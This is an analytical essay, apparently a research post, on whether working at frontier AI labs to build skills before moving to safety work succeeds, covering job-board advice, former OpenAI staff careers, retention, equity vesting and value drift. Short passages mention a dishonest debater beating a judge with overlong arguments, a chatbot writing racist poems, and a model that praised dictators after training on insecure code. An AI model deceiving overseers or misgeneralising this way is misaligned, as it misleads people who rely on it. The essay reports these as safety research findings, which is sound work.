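Cotton-Barratt could accept the comparison only if it were softened to say that it "may be more appropriate" and acknowledged that thoughtful people disagree about whether to slow AI down. Rohin Shah pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's version of the paragraph would apply just as well to Anthropic. The comparison fits safety staff, who try to make the company's own product less dangerous. Someone who joins to learn and then leave is more like a chemist who trains at a tobacco company to do cancer research elsewhere. Most people would ask why the chemist didn't train at a drug company instead, and Mowshowitz asks the equivalent question about AI.

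### From disclaimers to "almost any roles"

Before the dispute, the job board described OpenAI as a leading company and mentioned only that there were news stories about its safety work. One commenter called this misleading and far too positive, since the stories were about safety staff leaving. Barnes agreed that the text needed updating and changed it on 5 July. In the new disclaimer, 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and said it did "not necessarily recommend" others. Later that month, another reader could not find the disclaimer.

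On 8 August, Barnes changed the text again. It had said that 80,000 Hours recommended specific opportunities, and now said that it posted them. For all three leading labs, a link to "considerations" about working there became a link to concerns about doing harm. The OpenAI entry also mentioned concerns about the company's personnel practices and linked to a Washington Post article on contract terms that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Raemon called the change an improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, also welcomed it, but said that in warning a friend he would rather mention the threat to equity worth millions.

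By March 2026 the wording was far stronger. 80,000 Hours wrote on its job board that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI because of the company's record on safety and responsible development. It was confident in recommending only jobs in safety and security, which it thought could be extremely important if OpenAI built AGI within the next decade. It invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to get in touch for advice. Habryka had proposed something close to this in 2024, though his version also mentioned tobacco.

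The job board's list of employers gives a milder impression. In a 2026 copy, 80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind, noting that each group covered only safety, policy and security. If OpenAI had about 700 openings at the time, as in March 2026, the board was advertising about 4% of them. But the three companies each had more listed jobs than any other employer on the page, and 80,000 Hours described them identically, as companies "with teams working on alignment, policy, and security". A visitor who skims the list sees no difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt had warned about this kind of casual reader.

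80,000 Hours' career review changed much less. In September 2026 it still listed its last substantial update as August 2024. Staff had since made small edits, such as updating the names of government institutes and noting that OpenAI's legal struggle had continued into 2025. They had also added reading about work inside and outside AI companies, including a post about leaving Coefficient Giving for Anthropic. But the review still named the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and still said that highly powerful AI could arrive "potentially in the next few decades", although Todd was by then talking about the automation of AI research within a few years. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2024 that the review might become outdated quickly. Someone who read only the review in 2026 would learn of several concerns about OpenAI, but not that 80,000 Hours now recommended almost none of the jobs there.

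### Advice from elsewhere

Other people who advise on these careers disagree as much as the experts did in 2023. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post about safety jobs at frontier labs, still counts career capital as a major benefit. It says labs are among the best places to learn research and engineering on current AI systems, and are arguably more prestigious than before. It also counts the salary as a benefit, because savings let people take more risks later in their careers or pay for other people's work. The post adds that if AGI is only a few years away and will make human intellectual labour obsolete, it may be wise to accumulate money first. Savings would then be an unusual kind of career capital, because they would keep their value after skills had lost theirs.

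In 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a separate job site, labelled an OpenAI opening for a data centre security engineer as both direct high impact and "skill-building & building career capital". The job falls within the categories that Barnes had kept, but the site differs from 80,000 Hours in openly presenting training as a reason to take it.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives the opposite advice, telling every software engineer to stay away from the labs. It argues that no lab has described a workable way to align AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change the odds much, even one who resists the incentives. The post also raises a problem for people who plan to leave. An employee who helps make an important discovery about alignment may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company. General skills,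 such as knowing how to run a large experiment, would still transfer, but the employee's most valuable knowledge may not if it is secret. That loss would be greater at a lab with better safety research.

### A page for people already inside

In 2026, 80,000 Hours also published advice for people who had already taken these jobs. *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, first asks visitors whether they work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. Its examples are research, engineering, policy and operations jobs, so it includes many people whom the career review would have advised against joining. It tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and offers them a conversation with an adviser.

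In 2023, 80,000 Hours encouraged people to see a lab job as a way to build career capital that they could use over a long career. It now tells lab employees that their career capital will soon lose its value and that they should use it while they can. It does not say whether they should do so by staying or leaving, and its examples include both. Current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded a research group, the AI Futures Project.

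80,000 Hours says there are dozens of such cases among current and former employees of frontier companies. It chose the examples to encourage people to act, so they show what is possible for someone with lab experience rather than what usually happens. Dozens would be a small fraction of the thousands of people who have worked at these companies, though most of those people never intended to work on safety.

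## What have people who left frontier companies gone on to do?

80,000 Hours' "dozens of examples" include some impressive careers. The six people below all left OpenAI and later took senior posts in government or at independent research organisations.

| | Work at OpenAI | Years at OpenAI | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | 2017–2021 | Alignment Research Center; US government |
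| Geoffrey Irving | Led an alignment team | 2017 to about 2019 | Google DeepMind; UK government; Resolution |
| Beth Barnes | Alignment research | From about 2019, left by 2022 | METR |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research | More than six, to 2024 | AVERI |
| Jade Leung | Led governance work | 2021–2023 | UK government |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | 2022–2024 | AI Futures Project |

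All six did safety or governance work at OpenAI. Their careers are good evidence that people can take what they learn in such a job to safety work elsewhere, but much weaker evidence for taking a capabilities job to build skills and then leaving for safety work.

### The governance staff

Brundage's work after OpenAI follows most directly from what he did there. According to Brundage, his teams started OpenAI's programme for having outsiders probe its models for dangers, and drove the first several of its system cards, the reports on testing that a company publishes with a new model. He then cofounded AVERI, a think tank that wants independent auditors to check the safety claims of every frontier company. He said in an interview, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), that he learned at OpenAI that companies were working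 out the norms for such checks by themselves, and that nobody forced them to involve outside experts. Few outsiders have run a testing programme from the company's side, and someone who has will know where an audit is likely to go wrong, although a careful outsider could have reached the same conclusion about the norms.

By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier companies, so Brundage's industry contacts may also have helped. But he had a lot of career capital before he joined OpenAI, from a doctorate on science and technology policy, a research post at Oxford and some time at the US Department of Energy.

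Leung knew even more about her subject before she joined OpenAI. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. The OECD's profile, *Jade Leung*, dates her Oxford doctorate in AI governance to 2019. At OpenAI she led work on safety standards, international cooperation and the regulation of the most advanced systems, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*. She is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reports that she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while keeping her AISI job.

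These biographies list Leung's posts but not what she learned in them. She probably learned in her two years at OpenAI how a frontier company decides what to test and when to release, which is useful at an institute that tests that company's models. But with her record, she might well have got a senior job at AISI without that experience.

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, which 80,000 Hours calls influential. He has said that he learned useful things at OpenAI. But some of the attention he gets comes from having risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company, and nobody can sensibly plan to gain credibility that way.

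### The early alignment researchers

Christiano, Irving and Barnes knew one another at OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when he arrived in 2017, Christiano was already sketching ways to align AI systems that reason in language. Irving later hired Barnes, who tested one of the resulting ideas.

Debate was proposed as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems would argue about a question in front of a human judge, and the honest one might win by pointing out the other's mistakes. Barnes tested this with people in place of the AI systems. They argued about physics problems whose answers the judge did not know. When she found a way for a dishonest debater to win, she changed the rules to prevent it and tried again. After several rounds, she found a trick she could not prevent, in which the dishonest debater gives an argument so long and complicated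 that neither side can find the error. The honest debater suspects a flaw but can't say where it is, so the judge concludes that there isn't one. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

Barnes's experiments needed patient people and clever rules more than a frontier model, so in principle a university could have run them. OpenAI provided the salary and the colleagues. In 2022 Barnes and one of those colleagues, Christiano, set up a project to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. It became independent as METR in December 2023, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. Barnes had also done work similar to METR's current work while at OpenAI, where she checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*.

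Irving says that training models taught him to distrust the assumption that good behaviour in one area will carry over to another. After OpenAI he went to DeepMind, where around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot whose main task was to answer factual questions. The team had trained it fairly successfully not to say racist things. After they trained it on poetry as well, it still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions, but it would write horribly racist poems. Irving worries that the assumption will fail when AI becomes more capable than people. His new nonprofit, Resolution, looks for theoretical reasons to expect that a method will keep working.

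Others drew the opposite lesson from similar experience. Irving remembers discussing this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, who thought that if you train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then make it larger, the good behaviour will generalise. Both men had access to the same models and colleagues, so a lab job can deepen a person's understanding of the problem without determining what they conclude about it.

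Christiano has moved between the two sides more than once. He founded the Alignment Research Center, then became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will be a non-voting observer on the company's own board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as having a seat there too. The Foundation adds that in his government job he will recuse himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He had worked on such evaluations for the government, so it loses some of his expertise.

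Barnes said in a forum comment that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. Someone who plans to move from a lab to an independent evaluator should expect to do the same.

These three people worked together, so their careers are not independent evidence. They joined a small company in its first years and worked with others who were inventing the field. A new recruit to a company with hundreds of openings, many of them in sales, is unlikely to have that experience. Four of the six people in the table (Christiano, Irving, Brundage and Leung) had also finished doctorates before they joined OpenAI, so they did not arrive as beginners.

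### Capabilities work that turned out to be useful

Two earlier jobs come closer to testing the strategy. In one, before joining OpenAI, Irving co-led a project at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove mathematical theorems, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. This was general AI research. Resolution now plans to have AI systems do much of its mathematics and to use proofs as one way to check whether automated research has made real progress. Irving's years on theorem proving very likely contributed something to that plan.

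Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developers add computing power and data. She wanted to forecast progress, but a company can also use scaling laws to decide how to train its next model. METR has since become known for measuring progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Her earlier job probably helped with this, since the subject is similar.

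In both cases, general work at a company seems to have contributed to safety work years later, as the strategy predicts, but neither biography gives learning as the reason for taking the job. Irving was also an experienced researcher by then, with a Stanford doctorate and years of work on computational physics, some of it at Pixar. The strategy's supporters need a different kind of example, such as an engineer who joined a lab to learn how to train large models, left after three years as planned, and now does safety research that they couldn't have done otherwise. There may be many such people, but they are less likely than the head of a research institute to have a public biography.

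### Moving to another lab

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to found Anthropic. They had learned enough at OpenAI to start a frontier company, and they said they wanted to build AI more safely. Whether this counts as a success depends on one's view of Anthropic. Someone who believes that a careful company at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely could call it the most important thing former OpenAI staff have done, while someone who fears acceleration will see a new competitor in the race that was built with skills learned at OpenAI.

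The founders left one lab and started another, so on either view they are not an example of learning at a frontier company and then leaving for safety work elsewhere. The same applies to staff such as Todor Markov, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, even when their new job is in safety research. Their skills may transfer perfectly, but most of the concerns about working at a frontier company (the pay, the incentives and the contribution to acceleration) still apply. Any count of people who leave should therefore list them separately.

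The results also depend on when people are counted. A count in 2020 would have shown Irving moving from one lab to another, and a study that ended after three years would have missed his move to government. He spent about four more years at DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he thought he could do more good there and was relieved to have work he felt confident was good overall. He was uncomfortable that safety research at a lab also speeds up AI, though he thought the benefits were greater in many cases.

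### What safety employers look for

If lab experience is unusually good preparation for safety work, the people who hire for that work should want it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that a shortage of technical staff had limited METR's growth more than a shortage of money. METR pays roughly the same cash salaries as the AI companies but can't offer valuable equity. She admitted that new staff get less mentoring there than at a large company, which has many more specialists, but they improve because METR gives them a lot of responsibility early.

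Barnes thinks people underestimate how much they learn this way. If someone wants to join a bigger organisation to develop leadership skills, she would tell them to lead a project that needs a leader now. She generally advises people that they should probably not go to a lab unless they have a particular reason to think they would fit better there than at a nonprofit or in government. She has an interest in saying this because she competes with the labs for recruits, but she has also worked at two labs and seen which of her own staff do well.

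Resolution is looking for machine learning engineers and researchers to run experiments, and for strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists to work on theory. A few years at a lab would be good preparation for the experimental work, while the theorists will mostly come from universities. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and concedes that this may reduce their opportunities. It also says that a shortage of experienced researchers is holding back the founding of new organisations. If other employers behave the same way, beginners need to train somewhere else first, which is a reason to join a lab if they can't find a better place.

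Brundage told Kahn that a team of AI auditors might combine people from an accounting or audit firm, a cybersecurity company that tests systems by attacking them, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. None of them would need to have worked at a frontier company. Kahn adds that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the companies auditors would examine often hire those who do.

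Barnes, Irving and Brundage all came from OpenAI, but in these accounts none of them requires applicants to have worked at a lab, even though they might be expected to overrate experience like their own. They ask for technical ability and for people who can work without much supervision. Three employers are a small sample, but their descriptions suggest that a lab job is one of several ways to become employable, and that an applicant with a good record from elsewhere would be considered.

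Newcomers can also learn from former lab staff without joining a lab. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, has profiles of Brundage and Christiano on its website. A fellow can learn from Brundage how a company handles outside testing, but won't learn to run a training job on thousands of chips. Counting the alumni who work in safety isn't enough to tell whether such a fellowship is better than a lab job, because MATS selects people who already want to do that work.

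The value of being inside a lab also changes. Barnes argued in 2025 that research on open models, which anybody can download, was often just as productive, and that a lab's security rules can make it awkward to run those models there. Researchers have studied the problem behind Irving's racist poems without a lab's resources. In work on "emergent misalignment", for example, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise dictators. Irving notes that some research of this kind has used small, open models. An outsider would have found it much harder to learn the same lesson in 2022, when Irving worked on Sparrow. But access may get worse again. Resolution expects some of the best models to remain unavailable to the public for long periods from now on, and thinks outside researchers may need much stronger security before companies will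 share them.

### Similar posts without a lab job

Two of AISI's senior staff who came from government offer a rough comparison with people who left frontier companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in late 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to his government biography, *Interim Director*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that he had worked in government since 2007. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, was a civil servant who worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees before leading AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

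Of these four AISI leaders, two had worked at frontier companies and two had made their careers in government. The two from companies, Leung and Irving, were chief technology officer and chief scientist. This may mean that lab experience helps most with technical posts, though with only four people the pattern may be chance. Burnikell was in charge of the technical teams for a time without having worked at a lab, so a lab job is not essential for managing such work.

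Resolution names seven founders and lists jobs at AI companies for only one, Irving. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of statistical theory to alignment. The other five come from Timaeus or from AISI's alignment team.

Some people reached these posts without working at a lab, so a lab job isn't necessary, though it could still help. Murfet might have been an even better director after three years at DeepMind, and Leung might have reached AISI sooner without working at OpenAI. Comparing famous individuals can't settle whether a lab job helps, because no one can observe how the same person would have done on the other route.

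### The people nobody counts

Success stories also don't show how many people tried. Suppose 36 former employees now do valuable safety work. The success rate would be 50% if 72 people had joined with that plan, but 5% if 720 had. The "dozens" that 80,000 Hours mentions include people who never left their company, so readers can't use that figure to calculate the rate.

Public information about people who leave is skewed towards those who resign with a warning, because their departures make the news. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Steven Adler had left OpenAI after four years as a safety researcher and that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". The cases that would count against the strategy are the hardest to find. An engineer who took a job to learn, stopped worrying about AI and is still there ten years later would not make the news, and neither would one who left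 on time, failed to find a safety job and went to work for a bank.

Barnes has tried to account for failures when judging a related plan, joining a lab in the hope of making colleagues more cautious. She thinks the record looks "pretty bad", because many people have tried this and a lot of them gave up and left. In her view, only a small minority did well. Some of those who gave up on influencing their colleagues presumably still left with useful skills. Her judgement comes from memory and from the people she happens to know.

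Even with a complete list, we would not know what the same people would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 people take lab jobs to learn and 30 of them are doing safety work five years later. If 25 out of 100 similar people who trained elsewhere are also doing safety work by then, the lab jobs account for 5 of the 30. Labs choose very able applicants, who would probably have succeeded in many places, and this makes lab training look better than it is. Selection may also make it look worse. Barnes thinks that labs screen out some people with very strong principles, and those may be the people most likely to leave when they planned to.

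### A study that would answer the question

A researcher could learn a good deal by recording people's plans before they start a capabilities job. The study would enrol applicants when they receive an offer and ask what they want to learn, when they intend to leave and what they would do instead. It would then compare those who accept with those who decline, since a company had judged both groups good enough to hire.

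People who decline an offer may care more about safety to begin with, so the researcher should also record how worried each person is about AI and what they have already done about it. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer would make a useful second comparison, because they had no chance to refuse but resemble those who narrowly got one.

The researcher would then follow everyone for at least five years, including those who stay at a lab, move to another or leave AI. Job titles alone would not show whether the lab had made people better at their work, so safety employers could assess samples of it without knowing where each person had trained. The researcher should also ask how much of their time people spend on safety work, and whether confidentiality agreements prevent them from using what they know.

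80,000 Hours is well placed to do this because its advisers already talk to people who are deciding whether to accept such jobs. It could produce a first answer within months by searching its records for everyone who told an adviser about a lab offer between 2018 and 2023 and asking them what they do now. Some would not reply, and those who had drifted away from safety might be the least likely to, but public career profiles could fill some of the gaps.

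The main obstacle is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

people in each group, where a and b are the shares of the two groups who end up in safety work. If 45% of the lab group and 35% of the other group do so, n is about 370. The two groups together would then need about 740 people, all with offers of capabilities jobs and plans to do safety work later, and they would be hard to find. If the shares are 55% and 35%, n falls to 93, which might be feasible if several advisers and fellowships combined their records. A study of that size could tell applicants whether a lab job makes a large difference to their chances, but it would probably miss a difference of ten percentage points.

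## What keeps people from leaving, or changes their minds?

Until someone runs such a study, the best evidence on how often people leave is data on whole workforces. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated how many of each company's hires were still there two years later. The last two columns of the table extend its figures by assuming that people leave at a constant rate.

| | Still there after two years | Leave each year | Gone after three years |
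|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 45% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 49% |

These estimates are rough. SignalFire based them on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, and it has an interest in advertising the database it used. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. Semafor, in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), pointed out that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess. Still, people clearly do leave. SignalFire (2026) reported annual turnover of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, lower than any figure in the table, although new recruits usually leave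 more often than long-serving staff.

Most people who leave DeepMind join another frontier AI company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% includes people who founded start-ups or joined other technology firms, as well as anyone who moved to independent safety work. If the same shares applied to the 31% of recruits who leave DeepMind within three years, about 12% of all recruits would have gone somewhere other than these three rivals.

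In the earlier worked example, three years at a lab were worthwhile for someone who did no harm there only if they were at least 71% likely to move to safety work. Most lab staff never planned to move, so the 12% figure is not a forecast for someone who does plan to. But a recruit who puts their own chance at 80% is claiming to be very different from their future colleagues, and should be able to explain why.

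Zeki also found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7. A company that grows quickly will have a high ratio even if many people quit. Zeki put the average yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If 2025 was a typical year, about 7 people left Anthropic for every 100 who were there at the start of it (152 ÷ (22 − 1)), and about 21 left OpenAI (97 ÷ (5.7 − 1)). Anthropic does seem to keep its staff better, which is a problem for a plan that depends on leaving.

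### How equity rewards staying

Golden handcuffs are pay and equity arranged so that leaving early is costly. They work through vesting, in which a company promises shares to a new employee but hands them over in instalments, often with none before a first date called the cliff. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes four years of vesting with a one-year cliff as the standard model. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which turn into shares once earned, also require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

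A company normally fixes the number of shares at the start, so unvested shares become a bigger reason to stay whenever the price rises. In April 2026, investors bought shares from Anthropic's staff and other holders at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

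Suppose an engineer joined in April 2026 with a grant of 40,000 shares (an invented number), vesting 10,000 a year. The grant was worth about $1.04 million at the April price and $3.32 million at $83 a share. The table shows what the engineer gives up by leaving at the end of each year. In the last column, the company also grants 10,000 new shares each year-end, vesting over four years, as companies often do for people they want to keep.

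| Leaves after | Given up at $25.91 | Given up at $83 | Given up at $83, with yearly top-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.78 million | $2.49 million | $3.32 million |
| 2 years | $0.52 million | $1.66 million | $3.11 million |
| 3 years | $0.26 million | $0.83 million | $2.70 million |
| 4 years | nothing | nothing | $2.08 million |

Without top-ups, leaving costs the engineer nothing after four years, which makes that a natural time to go. With them, leaving always costs at least about $2 million. The rise in the share price also more than tripled the cost of leaving after a year, although the job and the engineer's plans had not changed.

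OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), though a few huge grants can pull an average well above what most people get. At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of this had vested. The unvested $46 billion comes to $8.7 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, but the distribution is very uneven, since the chief financial officer's options alone were worth roughly $1 billion.

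Vested shares do much less to keep people, because those who leave normally keep them. They used to be hard to sell. In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. For the sale it planned in February 2026, the minimum was 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. These rules gave people a reason to stay for the first year or two. After that they could leave and still sell, whereas OpenAI had once threatened to exclude a leaver from future sales.

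Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so staff can sell them more easily. They could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a staged schedule that also covers former employees, so nobody has to stay to sell. An early employee who has vested and sold a few million dollars' worth of shares is much freer to leave than one whose wealth is only on paper, but someone who joins today has no vested shares to sell.

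Some companies have removed the vesting cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change in summer 2025. OpenAI said it wanted to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had earned any shares, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Removing the cliff also helps anyone who discovers within weeks that the job is harmful.

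Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, when the company still had a six-month cliff before equity began to vest. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that none of his Anthropic equity had vested. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of training a large model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His work was close to what 80,000 Hours thinks speeds AI up most, so his case shows that someone can do such work for years and still give up a fortune to leave. But he had moved to a second lab first, and he still owned equity in OpenAI, which must have made the loss easier to bear.

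### What the money can do

High pay can also make the later safety work possible. In the example, the shares that vest in one year are worth $830,000. If tax takes half, the rest would give someone $140,000 a year for almost three years. That person could work on a problem no funder will pay for, or take a low-paid job at a nonprofit.

They could also give the money away. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million in equity after the IPO. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Both estimates rely on models, and Reuters could not verify either. But even one person with $100 million would have more than seven times the $13 million that Miles Brundage's think tank, AVERI, set out to raise.

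A person who stays for another year to earn money for safety work may have a good reason, depending on what safety organisations lack. Beth Barnes said METR was shorter of technical staff than of money, so a good engineer who stays at a lab and sends METR $400,000 is giving it what it needs less. AVERI, however, was still $5.5 million short of its target in January 2026. It also matters whether the person has given any money yet.

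### How surroundings change beliefs

People may also stay because they no longer think they ought to leave. In the replies that 80,000 Hours published, Expert 1 said that people at capabilities labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that much of this came from motivated reasoning and social conformity. Expert 4 imagined someone who goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to appreciate the systems they build. This person eventually agrees that the risk is overblown, though they never heard an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

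Expert 1 also described people who get comfortable, keep getting promoted, and never get around to the safety work they had planned. They may be as worried about AI as ever, so asking about their beliefs would not identify them.

Differences in who applies could also explain what Expert 1 noticed. People who expect alignment to be easy are more willing to join a lab, so they would be common there even if nobody changed their mind. High pay brings in others who may never have thought much about the risk. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching (Fortune, 2026). The study proposed earlier could distinguish these explanations if researchers asked people for their opinions again a few years after they joined.

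80,000 Hours points out that colleagues may change a person's mind with good arguments. Lab employees work with the newest models every day and may know things that worried outsiders don't. If they are right that the danger is smaller than those outsiders think, a newcomer who comes to agree has corrected a mistake, and leaving for safety work would be a waste. Before starting, newcomers can write down what evidence would make them less worried, so they can later tell whether such evidence changed their mind or they merely stopped thinking about the danger. For example, someone who wrote "a reliable way to detect deception in large models" and later sees one working has a reason their earlier self would accept for worrying less.

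In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they have to get there first because nobody will act responsibly. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

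This is one man's impression after four months at Anthropic, and he also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. But if he is right, an employee can stay just as frightened of AI and still conclude that the responsible thing is to help their company win.

### Data on value drift

Little data exists on how often people who want to do good stop wanting to, and none compares lab employees with similar people elsewhere. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), charity founder Joey Savoie looked at 38 people he had known in the effective altruism movement about five years earlier. Just over half had dropped out or become much less involved, and the more committed people were more likely to have stayed. At a constant rate, roughly 14% would drift away each year, leaving a little under two thirds after three years, which is below the 71% that the worked example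 requires.

The comparison is loose because Savoie relied on his own acquaintances and judgement, and people become less active for many reasons, such as illness or having children. His figures also don't show whether working at a lab makes drift more likely. People who go straight into safety work drift too, but the worked example assumed that they never do, which favours that path.

Researchers have studied law students for longer. Many start out wanting to work for the public interest, for example by defending poor clients, and end up at firms that serve companies. Robert Stover's *Making It and Breaking It* (1989) follows students at the University of Denver. About a third named a public interest job as their first choice when they began law school, but only about a sixth did when they finished.

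Like people who join labs to learn, law students are able, often idealistic, and surrounded by others heading for well-paid jobs. But Stover did not compare his students with similar people who had not gone to law school, and some students may have learned that public interest jobs were scarce or did not suit them. Students also change their plans before they have a salary to lose. A lab employee who wants to leave has to give up a salary they already have, which is probably harder.

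Better evidence comes from a lottery at New York University's law school, which the economist Erica Field analysed in 2009. The lottery assigned admitted students one of two aid offers with the same monetary value. One group took out loans, which the school would repay if they did public interest work. The other paid no tuition, but had to pay the school back if they did not do such work. Students offered free tuition were about a third more likely to go into public interest law. Because the offers were assigned at random, this gap is unlikely to come from existing differences between the two groups.

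The effect may differ in size for lab employees, who gain equity rather than debt. But the result suggests that how money is structured can affect people's career choices even when the amount stays the same. An employee who has already promised their next shares to a charity may find it easier to leave than one who plans to buy a house with them.

### Restrictions after leaving

OpenAI's old exit agreements were unusually harsh, but other companies also restrict people who leave. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set period. Fortune (2025) mentioned "strict noncompetes" as one way AI companies try to keep researchers. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that DeepMind used clauses lasting six months or up to a year for some staff in Britain, and paid them during that time.

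In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law makes nearly all non-competes void. Even in Britain, they may do little to stop people from building skills at an AI company and then leaving for safety work. Depending on its wording, a clause that bars people from joining competitors may still let them join a university, a nonprofit or the AI Security Institute. It could even help by removing the most tempting alternative to safety work. The main risk is to people who want to start an organisation that builds or sells AI tools, because a former employer might regard it as a competitor. If they read the clause before signing the contract, they can still ask for a change.

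Anthropic had also included non-disparagement agreements in some severance packages. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing the terms. He said people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. His statement came after OpenAI's agreements had become a scandal, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would have behaved without public pressure.

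California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier AI developers from punishment for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who took a capabilities job for the training may not be covered, although the state's general protections for people who report illegal acts would still apply. SB 53 also doesn't give anyone a right to take their concerns to the press. Someone who joins to learn and expects to blow the whistle if things go wrong should find out before accepting the job whether it is covered.

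Shares in a former employer can also make it harder to get a job in government or at an independent evaluator, which is why Barnes sold hers.

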